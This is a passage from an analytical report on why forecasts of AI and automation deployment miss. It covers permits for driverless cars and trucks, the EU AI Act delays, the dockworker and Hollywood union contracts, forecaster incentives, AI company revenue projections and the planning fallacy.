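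Chinese cities require permits, often for one district at a time, but several have actively encouraged the industry. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go taxi service, said in late 2015 that it would have self-driving cars in commercial use within three years. It began selling rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, more than three and a half years late. In 2021 it aimed to serve 65 cities by 2025. By October 2025 Apollo Go had reached 22, including some outside China, a level error of about 0.34. It was then giving 250,000 driverless rides a week, a figure Waymo had reached that spring, so the two companies were at a similar stage under very different governments.

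Trucks are the clearest case of a rule holding up deployment. California banned driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test such trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the new rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The companies must log 500,000 miles at each testing stage, ten times the requirement for cars. But in 2021 Aurora had expected to launch in late 2023, so its forecast was more than a year too early even in Texas.

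Agrawal and colleagues give regulation a larger role. They report that only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022, and infer that more than half the states did not permit it. They call the lack of a consistent framework, especially at the federal level, the most critical barrier. But a state without a testing law doesn't necessarily forbid testing. They also note that Google tested legally in California before the state had a testing law, because a safety driver was in the car. All but seven states had adopted a law or executive order on some aspect of automated vehicles, though many of these only set up a committee or dealt with insurance. We therefore can't tell from a count of laws how much time companies lost.

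### Who pays after a crash

After an ordinary crash, the insurer of the driver at fault usually pays. If nobody is driving, an injured person can sue the taxi company for running the service carelessly, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. Waymo both runs its taxis and develops their software, so it is the obvious defendant for either claim.

Paying for ordinary crashes doesn't seem to have held Waymo back. California requires a company to show that it can cover $5 million in damages, which is small compared with the cost of a fleet. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. If that holds, insurance should eventually be cheaper for driverless taxis than for ordinary ones. But insurers have to consider that one software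 fault can affect every car at once. Waymo's recall over construction zones covered almost 4,000 cars.

Liability has a greater effect on what companies sell to private owners. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for crashes that its hands-off system causes, but the system works only in slow traffic on certain roads. Tesla's supervised software leaves the owner responsible for watching the road, but the company can still be held liable. In 2019 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. If a company promised buyers a car that they didn't need to supervise, it would have no driver to share the blame with.

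The verdict came more than six years after the crash, so courts have given forecasters little evidence to use. Regulators and prosecutors act sooner. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the governor suspended Uber's testing within days, even though the state had been permissive. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

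### Chatbots could launch first

OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT. Regulators could object only once people were using it, and Italy's data protection authority did so at the end of March 2023, four months after the release. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

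A block on software is also easier to get around than a ban on cars, such as one keeping Waymo off California freeways, because people can hide their location online. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a person's location rose.

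Chatbot companies could launch without prior approval, so they avoided the kind of wait that Cruise and Waymo had in California. This probably explains less of chatbots' speed than it seems to, because driverless cars were also slow to arrive in Texas, where companies did not have to wait for a permit. Governments also tend to require advance approval where mistakes can kill, so strict rules and high reliability thresholds usually go together.

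### Forecasting the rules themselves

Even a deadline set by law can prove too early. A 2012 California law required the DMV to finish its rules for driverless cars by January 2015, but the agency was more than three years late. In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set national rules. Many in the industry expected it to become law, but the Senate never passed it. Congress was considering a new bill with nearly the same name in May 2026, according to Sidley.

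The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. Companies that had expected to need approval for their products by August gained more than a year, and forecasts that the duties would hold up sales from that month had to be moved back by as long.

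Rules can also be stricter or arrive sooner than forecast. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained no specific duties for companies that make general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The final law, passed in 2024, included such duties, and they began to apply in August 2025, three years before the last of the postponed duties. The Digital Omnibus also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, which took effect on December 2, 2026. A company that expected the amendment only to loosen regulation would have had little more than four months to adapt.

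## Labor resistance and union bargaining

Some deployments need workers' agreement as well as a regulator's. A container port on the US East or Gulf Coast must negotiate with the dockworkers' union before it can buy an automated crane, and it is not allowed to use some kinds of crane at all until the end of September 2030.

Workers can bargain for a contract clause and strike to get it, lobby for a law, fight a local permit, or refuse to use a tool. What works depends on how easily an employer can manage without them. Dockworkers have leverage because most containerized goods have to pass through a few large ports. Nearly everyone who writes for the big Hollywood studios belongs to the Writers Guild, so the studios cannot easily replace strikers. Ride-hailing drivers have mostly turned to lawmakers because passengers in many cities can take a Waymo if drivers stop work. A law that reserves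 a task for a licensed person, as aviation rules do for airline pilots, protects workers even if they never strike. Most American workers have little protection of any kind, and only about 6 percent of those in the private sector belong to a union.

Unions often ask for money or information rather than a ban on new technology. In 1959 nearly 500,000 American steelworkers went on strike when their employers tried to remove a clause about disclosing how new machinery would cut workers' hours. Months later they won a raise and kept the clause, as Fortune (2024) recounts. Lisa Kresge, a labor researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that unions mainly object to how employers introduce technology and who bears the burden.

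### What the port contract allows

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts. In October 2024 its members held their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. They returned to work after three days with a promise of 62 percent more pay over six years, but no agreement on automation. The Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* lists two extensions of the old contract before the union and employers signed a new one on March 11, 2025. Nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved it. Fortune (2025) reports that top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63.

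The employers' group, USMX, has published the contract. Its rules depend on the equipment:

| Technology | Rule until September 30, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Terminals or container equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New remotely operated cranes that stack containers in the yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks |
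| Yard cranes of this type already in use | Allowed with their existing staffing |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing and job protection, or after arbitration |
| Minor technology with no effect on jobs | Can skip the procedure if the union and employer chairs of a joint committee agree |

The ban on full automation predates the strike. FreightWaves described the same wording in the contract the union was negotiating in 2018. Together, the two contracts rule out a fully automated terminal on these coasts for 12 years, however good the machines become.

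For other equipment, the contract mostly adds time and cost. An employer that wants new technology must notify the union, and the local parties then have 120 days to negotiate. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If it fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings. A contested project can therefore take seven months plus the hearings. The employer may not buy the equipment until the procedure is over, so it cannot have a crane built in the meantime. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

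The staffing rule probably matters more than the seven months, which is a short time for equipment that lasts decades. According to the Journal of Commerce (2024), remotely operated yard cranes have worked at the Port of Virginia and at Bayonne, New Jersey, since 2014 with the union's agreement, and one worker can run several at once. Suppose a port buys 12 new cranes that three people could run. The contract requires 12 operators while ships and trucks are both at the terminal. If that happens for 4,000 hours a year and an operator costs $100 an hour including benefits, the nine extra operators cost $3.6 million a year.

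These cranes can still pay for themselves by stacking containers more densely, which helps most at a port with no room to expand. Bayonne chose them because its yard was small. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 to the 116 it already had, so the union's terms have not stopped this kind of automation.

### Would US ports have automated sooner?

GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones. Nine of the foreign ports had automated equipment for moving containers, but only four of the American ports did. Rotterdam opened the first automated terminal in 1993, about two decades before most of the American ports that use such equipment adopted it.

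Supply-chain researcher Chris Tang told CBS News that American ports lag partly because unions have blocked the technology. People in the industry told GAO that labor agreements make automation harder, but they also cited port size and the type of traffic. One estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to have a chance of recovering the investment, and most American ports handle less. Foreign ports also move more containers directly from one ship to another, which is easier to automate than loading trucks. Some American operators thought they would need 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost. The difference between nine ports and four is therefore an upper limit on the effect of unions, and probably well above the true effect.

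The West Coast is a better comparison because its dockworkers belong to a different union, which has allowed employers to automate since 2008. The region has the country's only fully autonomous cranes. Yet in the more than 15 years that operators have had permission, only three of the dozen container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated their yards.

Port automation is rare worldwide too. PortEconomics, a group of port researchers, counted fewer than 80 automated container terminals in 2025, or about 6 percent of the roughly 1,300 in the world. Many of the others are in countries where wages are too low for automation to save much, so the low worldwide share doesn't show that unions have no effect on automation in rich countries. Antwerp and Rotterdam have similar wages, traffic and access to equipment, but Rotterdam has automated much more. *Automation Processes in the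 Port Industry and Union Strategies* (Bottalico, 2022) describes Antwerp's unions as particularly watchful, which may be part of the reason.

No study seems to have measured how many years unions have delayed deployment. GAO looked for research on the effects of port automation and found too little to draw broad conclusions. A few disputes suggest how short the delays can be. *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023) describes several weeks of union action in Rotterdam in 2013, which ended in a compromise that allowed a new terminal with remotely controlled cranes to open. In Los Angeles in 2019, dockworkers opposed a permit for automated vehicles at one terminal and delayed it for several months.

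Disputes that end in a compromise are the easiest to find. Nearly half of the 32 automated terminals in Knatz and colleagues' survey had faced opposition from dockworkers, but the survey could not include operators that gave up on automating because it covered only automated terminals. A few operators told GAO that they had not adopted automated equipment because they expected resistance or feared harming their workforce.

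### Blocking progress or sharing the gains

ITIF (2024), a think tank that favors automation, argues that a victory for the dockworkers would encourage other unions to oppose new technology when American productivity growth is already close to stagnant. Supporters of automation often cite a World Bank ranking for 2023 in which no American port made the top 50 and East and Southeast Asian ports took 13 of the top 20 spots. The union disputes that comparison, according to *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify* (Schuler, 2024). The ranking measures how long ships spend in port, which depends on much more than cranes.

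The ILA says that it welcomes technology as long as a person remains in control, and that no machine can outperform skilled dockworkers. The second claim is too broad, but the evidence on speed supports the union more than its critics suggest. A 2021 report by the International Transport Forum, cited by Hansa (2021), found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Knatz and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which productivity was 7 to 15 percent lower at automated ports. A terminal manager told them that remotely operated ship cranes took 20 to 30 percent longer per container than cranes with a driver on board. The contract bans these remotely operated cranes, so the ban probably costs shippers little now. It will cost them more if the cranes improve before 2030.

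The same McKinsey study estimated that automated equipment could still cut operating expenses by 25 to 55 percent, and an employer may accept a slower crane if it saves enough in wages. The dispute between dockworkers and terminal owners is then mostly over who keeps the savings. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) says that employers want to move more cargo through crowded ports, not to eliminate jobs. If so, they should be willing to accept a rule that guarantees an operator for each crane, and they have signed one.

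The evidence on safety is mixed. One operator told GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated yard cranes and none in the months since. But the people consulted for the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2023) broadly agreed that automation could create immediate safety risks and lead to more surveillance. They also feared for the local community if money paid to dockworkers as wages instead went to foreign shipping companies as profit.

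Compensating workers need not stop a technology, as an older bargain shows. Dockworkers lost the work of packing and unpacking loose cargo when shipping containers arrived, and since 1960 employers have paid a royalty on containers that ILA members do not pack or unpack. The contract now includes three royalties of $1 per ton, two for extra pay and one for health care. Employers pay $30 on a container with ten tons of cargo, which is far too little to make anyone go back to loose cargo.

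### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. AI was a major issue in both strikes. Under the writers' contract, text produced by AI does not count as source material, so a studio cannot hand a writer a machine-written draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers if material they provide came from AI. Writers may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio cannot require them to use it.

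The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated mainly over digital copies of its members. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a copy and must describe how it will use the copy. If a copy made with the actor's participation plays scenes in that actor's place, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked. The union has less control over synthetic performers who resemble no real actor. A studio that wants to use one in a human role has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

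The writers' next negotiation went much faster and reached a surprise agreement within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In April, 90 percent of voting members approved the contract, according to the Writers Guild's own announcement (WGA, 2026). It lasts until May 1, 2030, and raises most minimum fees by only 1.5 percent in the first year, according to a WGA summary. Screen Daily reports that it keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that studios tell the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train generative AI. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, which is much weaker than a right to be paid or to refuse.

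The 2023 terms allow a studio to use AI to make a film but remove some of the savings, because the studio still has to pay a writer in full and an actor for days not spent on set. Any delay in deployment is hard to measure, since the terms took effect before chatbots could reliably write a full script that a studio would want to film.

### Drivers and the fight over robotaxis

The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, pushed for a California law requiring a trained person on board any self-driving vehicle heavier than about 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed bills with this requirement in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The vetoes made little difference to trucking at first, because the DMV's own ban on driverless trucks lasted until April 2026. If either bill had become law, self-driving trucks would still have needed a person in the cab after the ban ended.

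Unions have recently had more success against driverless taxis. The governor of Massachusetts planned to allow driverless ride services through a provision in an economic development bill. She dropped the provision in spring 2026 after union leaders met with one of her officials, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on *The Boston Globe*. The groups at the meeting included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers in the state. California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize in 2025, so union pressure may grow in Waymo's largest market.

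Boston city councilors proposed in 2025 that driverless cars carry a human safety operator. Petersen (2026), in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, reports that drivers' unions rallied against the company in Cambridge in October 2026 and that several groups told a city committee about the economic and safety risks they saw. New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Drivers' groups opposed the plan, and she withdrew it a month later because it lacked support in the legislature.

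A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require a "safety monitor" in each self-driving car, paid at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, thinks that protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger motive than safety. A car on the road for 20 hours a day that gives 170 rides a week, as Waymo's cars do in California, would need 140 hours of monitoring a week. At $16 an hour, that adds about $13 to every ride. Waymo could still operate legally in Minneapolis, but it would have little reason to.

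Competitors may join workers in resisting deployment when it serves their interests. Agrawal and colleagues note that in 2017 the Upstate Transportation Association in New York asked state legislators to ban Uber and Lyft from testing driverless cars in New York City. By September 2026 Uber was itself siding with a union to slow driverless cars. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) attributes this to Uber's rivalry with Waymo, not concern for workers.

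### Workers who wanted the tool

Chatbots met much less organized resistance at work, partly because employees often started using them before their employers had made any decision about them. A dockworkers' union can block a crane because the employer has to buy it and the members don't want it. A union that wanted to keep ChatGPT out of an office would have to persuade its own members to stop using it. Some programmers in METR's second trial were unwilling to give up AI for even half their tasks.

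Programmers could also expect to benefit from AI, at least at first, because it took over tedious parts of their work while they kept their salaries. A taxi driver gains nothing from being replaced by a driverless car. This may change if companies use coding agents to cut staff. Even then, programmers would find it hard to bargain as dockworkers do, because few American programmers belong to a union and a company can buy code from almost anywhere.

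### Did forecasters allow for resistance?

Many forecasts left out labor resistance by design. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers forecast what a lab could achieve, not what anyone would be allowed to use. In their best-known promises, carmakers gave a year and a product but no condition about workers. Even Dan Mayland, who told Reynolds what could upset his forecast of driverless rides, did not mention drivers' unions. Forecasters could have considered resistance, since the taxi trade was already lobbying in New York in 2017.

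Driverless cars were late even in Arizona and Texas, where drivers had little power to stop them, so allowing for unions would not have corrected the forecasts of the 2010s. Labor resistance is more likely to affect how widely the cars spread than when they first appear.

Keeping driverless cars out of New York City may have only a modest effect on national figures unless other cities do the same. The city has roughly 650,000 app-hailed rides a day, about 5 percent of the national total. If it stayed closed to driverless cars until 2030 and everything else went as the median LEAP expert expected, they would provide about 19 percent of rides nationally instead of 20. A dozen markets of that size would have to stay closed to lower the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' 8 percent.

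Union contracts are also easier to account for in a forecast than most obstacles, because they have end dates. Anyone who predicts a fully automated container terminal in Savannah or Houston before October 2030 must also expect the union to give up a ban it has held since 2018, in the middle of a contract that nearly all its voting members approved.

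## Incentives and judgment errors among forecasters

Some forecasters benefit from a predicted date even if it is wrong, while others try to be accurate but misjudge. Companies predicted earlier dates for driverless cars than researchers did, and had a financial reason to, because an early date can bring in money. The researchers' dates also passed without their predictions coming true, though most of the researchers had no cars to sell.

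A forecaster can have an incentive to predict an early date and also sincerely believe it. The psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues found in 1997 that people who expected a tax refund were more overoptimistic about when they would file their returns than people who did not. Nobody was paying them to predict an early date, but they wanted the money soon. An executive who owns shares in a robotaxi company may believe an overoptimistic launch date just as sincerely.

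### What an early date can buy

Suppose a start-up's driverless taxi service will be worth $10 billion on the day it opens. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year would pay about $2.3 billion for it today if opening day is eight years away, and $4.0 billion if it is five years away. Moving the opening date three years earlier raises the company's value by 73 percent, although the technology has not changed.

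Revenue projections can also affect a company's valuation. Before Anthropic went public, investors valued it partly on its projection of $190 to $200 billion in revenue for 2028 (Wang, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*). Press reports put the expected valuation at $1.5 to $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is roughly 8 to 10 times the projected revenue, so adding $10 billion to the projection could add $80 to $100 billion to the valuation.

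Employees paid partly in shares care about the deployment date because it affects the value of their shares. Customers may pay in advance. In October 2016, Tesla began selling a $3,000 option for "full self-driving capability" that its cars did not yet have.

Companies usually face limited consequences for missing a forecast date. Since 1995, American law has protected listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that carry proper warnings, although this protection excludes initial public offerings. A company can also replace a missed date with a new one, as Tesla did repeatedly while becoming the world's most valuable carmaker.

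Investors are less forgiving of revenue shortfalls. On December 4, 2026, AI stocks fell after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 12 percent that day, though a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled investors. OpenAI was already having trouble raising $20 billion, even after lowering its asking valuation.

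### Models of strategic forecasting

Economists have studied why even a well-informed forecaster might not report an honest estimate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, everyone shares a public estimate μ with precision ν. Each forecaster also has a private signal s with precision τ, such as an engineer's impression of a prototype. An honest forecast is the weighted average

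(τs + νμ)/(τ + ν).

Suppose the public estimate is that driverless taxis are 10 years away, a forecaster's private signal points to 4 years, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 7 years. She might say something else for either of two reasons:

- **Reputation.** She wants people to think her private information is good. If they assume she is honest, they can work back from 7 to her signal of 4. She herself expects the answer to be 7, so a signal of 4 will probably look three years off. She would rather have them infer a signal of 7, and for that she has to say 8.5.
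- **A contest.** Only the most accurate forecasters win, and they share the prize. Seven is her best guess, but if she moves a little further from the public estimate, she loses only a little accuracy and would share the prize with fewer people. In the version by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, the weight on her private signal rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and she says 6.3.

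When forecasters lean toward the public estimate to protect their reputations, their audience eventually notices. Their forecasts then stop leaning that way but become vaguer. A forecaster can credibly say that driverless taxis will arrive sooner than people expect, but not how much sooner.

Neither motive consistently makes forecasts earlier. If her signal had been 16 years, her honest forecast would be 13. Concern for her reputation would lower it to 11.5, and a contest would raise it to 13.7. Over many forecasts, the errors cancel out.

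Forecasts lean consistently toward early dates only when forecasters profit from how other people act on them. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave such forecasters out of their basic model. Marinovic and colleagues cite managers who want the market to think well of their company and analysts whose optimism brings business to their firm. Investors can allow for this bias by adding, say, two years to every company's date. But then a company that gives an honest date looks two years slower than it is, so companies have a reason to give early dates even when investors aren't fooled.

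Studies of stock analysts don't show which motive is usually stronger. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus and one, on stock recommendations, that fits the opposite pattern. They also report that analysts stay closer to the consensus when they are inexperienced or forecasting further ahead. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. It also found two kinds of behavior that the theory does not predict.

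### Companies' own revenue projections

If companies always overpredicted their own success, the revenue projections that AI companies show investors would be too high. Several were far too low:

| Company and period | Projection | Outcome | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $200 million, in December 2022 | Probably at least $400 million | 2 or more |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1 billion, in December 2022 | About $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
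| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion, around the start of the year | About $13.1 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025, base case | $2.2 billion, in February 2025 | $4.0 to $4.9 billion | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025, optimistic case | $3.7 billion, in February 2025 | $4.0 to $4.9 billion | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| OpenAI, annualized, end of November 2026 | About $62 billion | About $50 billion | 0.8 |

*ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) reported OpenAI's early projections, and Rappler carried the figure for 2023. By August 2023 the company was making around $80 million a month, according to Fortune (2023), so the last five months of that year alone should have brought in $400 million. The 2024 outcome is what OpenAI expected that September, as reported in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024). The 2025 goal comes from The Information,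 and the 2025 outcome comes from *OpenAI Misses User and Revenue Targets, Casting Doubt on IPO Timeline*, a page by the broker TMGM.

Anthropic's base case comes from Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025), and its optimistic case comes from Victor and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Projects Soaring Growth to $34.5 Billion in 2027 Revenue*. Its 2025 revenue is an estimate. The company made $1.2 billion in the first half of the year and $1.4 billion in the third quarter, and Fortune (2026) puts its annualized revenue at roughly $9 billion by the end of December, so it probably made between $1.4 billion and $2.25 billion in the fourth quarter.

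The same February projections put 2027 revenue at $12 billion in the base case and at most $34.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion, including $17 billion in the third quarter, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic may have set its base case low to beat it. Listed companies have often benefited from low expectations. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), by Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki, describes analysts who start the year too optimistic and then cut their estimates to a level the company can beat. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were about to sell shares.

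Anthropic seems to have been surprised by its own growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and instead saw 80-fold growth in the first quarter, on an annualized basis (Fortune (2026)). That means revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months, since tripling four times gives 81. Anthropic ran short of computing power and had to rent some from Elon Musk, whose companies compete with it. In the third quarter, expensive short-term computing helped push it back into an operating loss. The shortage suggests that the low forecast was sincere, because a company may show investors a modest figure while privately expecting more, but it gains nothing by ordering too little computing power.

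OpenAI's projections were also more accurate than outsiders' forecasts. In September 2024, the press reported that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. If revenue grew at a steady rate from the end of 2024, that total implied about $21 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey, which opened a few months after those reports, expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined.

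Companies have also projected far too much revenue. In 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and it later forecast $1 billion for 2025. By 2025 it had stopped funding the taxi business. Cruise was projecting sales of a service that barely existed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 were extrapolating from existing sales. That difference explains these errors better than self-interest does. OpenAI's 2022 projections are an exception, because they were too low even though ChatGPT had no paid version yet. The press also reports mostly on companies that succeed, so the table is missing the projections of failed AI start-ups.

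OpenAI's recent misses suggest that companies can become too confident after a few good years. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026. It is too early to judge its projection of about $200 billion in annual revenue by 2030, reported by Fortune (2025). Anthropic has raised its expectations too. In 2025, its most optimistic revenue projection for 2028 was $70 billion (Muppidi, *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow*), well under half its later projection of $190 to $200 billion. To reach the later figure, revenue would have to grow by about 75 percent a year from its level in the third quarter of 2026. It grew 47 percent in that quarter alone, though that was down from 144 percent in the quarter before.

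### Reasons to sound skeptical

Forecasters can also benefit from caution. Someone who shares the general view and turns out to be wrong has made the same mistake as many others. In the reputation model, forecasters are drawn toward what most people already believe, so when most people are skeptical, a forecaster who privately expects fast progress has a reason to play it down.

AI researchers became more cautious after their early forecasts failed. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote that the field was always "on the border of respectability". When funding returned in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. These researchers had also learned something about how hard the problem was, so it is impossible to say how much of their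 caution was meant to protect the field's reputation.

Forecasters can also give other people's motives too much weight. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a model that did well on security tasks might look dangerous and attract scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this one likely reason the median forecast was 62 percent when the best score reached 82 percent.

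At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told Reynolds that he had to judge whether this was hype, and that the remark influenced his forecast more than anything else. He gave a 40 percent chance for 2030, about twice the median expert's figure. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared within half a year of the date Hassabis had implied. Although the proof came from a rival company, and press reports had suggested that DeepMind was working on a different problem, anyone who dismissed the remark as hype would have been further off than someone who took it seriously.

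### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they have nothing to sell. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

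The students had missed deadlines before, but they thought about the steps in their current plan and not about how earlier plans had turned out. In a related experiment, the researchers asked some people to recall how long similar work had taken and connect that to the current task. About 60 percent of this group finished on time, compared with roughly 30 percent of those who were not asked to do this. People who predicted when somebody else would finish were not overoptimistic.

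"Exploring the 'Planning Fallacy'" (1994) found that students took 1.6 times as long to finish their theses as they expected. In 2012 Google promised self-driving cars within about five years, but it took about eight to open a driverless taxi service to the public, also 1.6 times as long. Honest forecasters can make errors of that size, though this doesn't rule out dishonesty.

The usual remedy is reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster sets the plan aside and looks up how similar projects turned out. Kahneman learned its value while helping to write a school textbook. His team expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how long comparable teams had taken, and the colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The colleague had not connected this with his own estimate until Kahneman asked. The team finished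 eight years later.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, collects the ratio of actual to forecast cost or time for each, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. The procedure was used early on, in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh that its promoters expected to cost £320 million. Records of earlier rail projects suggested that £400 million would have an 80 percent chance of being enough. This correction was in the right direction but much too small, as the city opened a shortened line in 2014 at a cost of £776 million.

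Forecasting from past cases works badly when none of them is a good comparison. Mayland considered the history of the seven Millennium problems, which had been open for about 100 years on average and of which mathematicians had solved only one. But only people had worked on them in that time. Forecasters of AI revenue had a similar difficulty. One rule of thumb among venture capitalists is that a very successful software start-up triples its revenue each year for two years, then doubles it each year for three. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), so even a careful forecast based on the best software companies would have been far too low.

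### Generalizing from one success

Andrej Karpathy thought self-driving was imminent after a single faultless ride. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, many of the first AI researchers similarly believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human intelligence, even though many brilliant chess players are not exceptional at anything else. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered it as growing explosively. A few years later, researchers there found that methods that had worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems.

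In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and both looked like predictions that had already failed.

Between 1959 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good made three forecasts about advanced AI, each for a date 16 to 24 years ahead. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that could design better machines, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994.

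Predictions of AI might cluster around 20 years away because of incentives, since a date that far off is soon enough to interest people and late enough that few will check it. The clustering might equally come from people who have no idea and choose a comfortable number. Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular suspicion that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths and found no support for it. Their sample has limits, though. Muehlhauser found that most predictions in a closely related collection came from three narrow groups. Nearly all of these predictions are also about what machines will be able to do, and give little information about how quickly people will use them.

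### When growth outruns the forecast

People tend to extend growth in a straight line even when they can see it speeding up. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index grew about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer was about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct figure. In later experiments, showing people more data points did not help.

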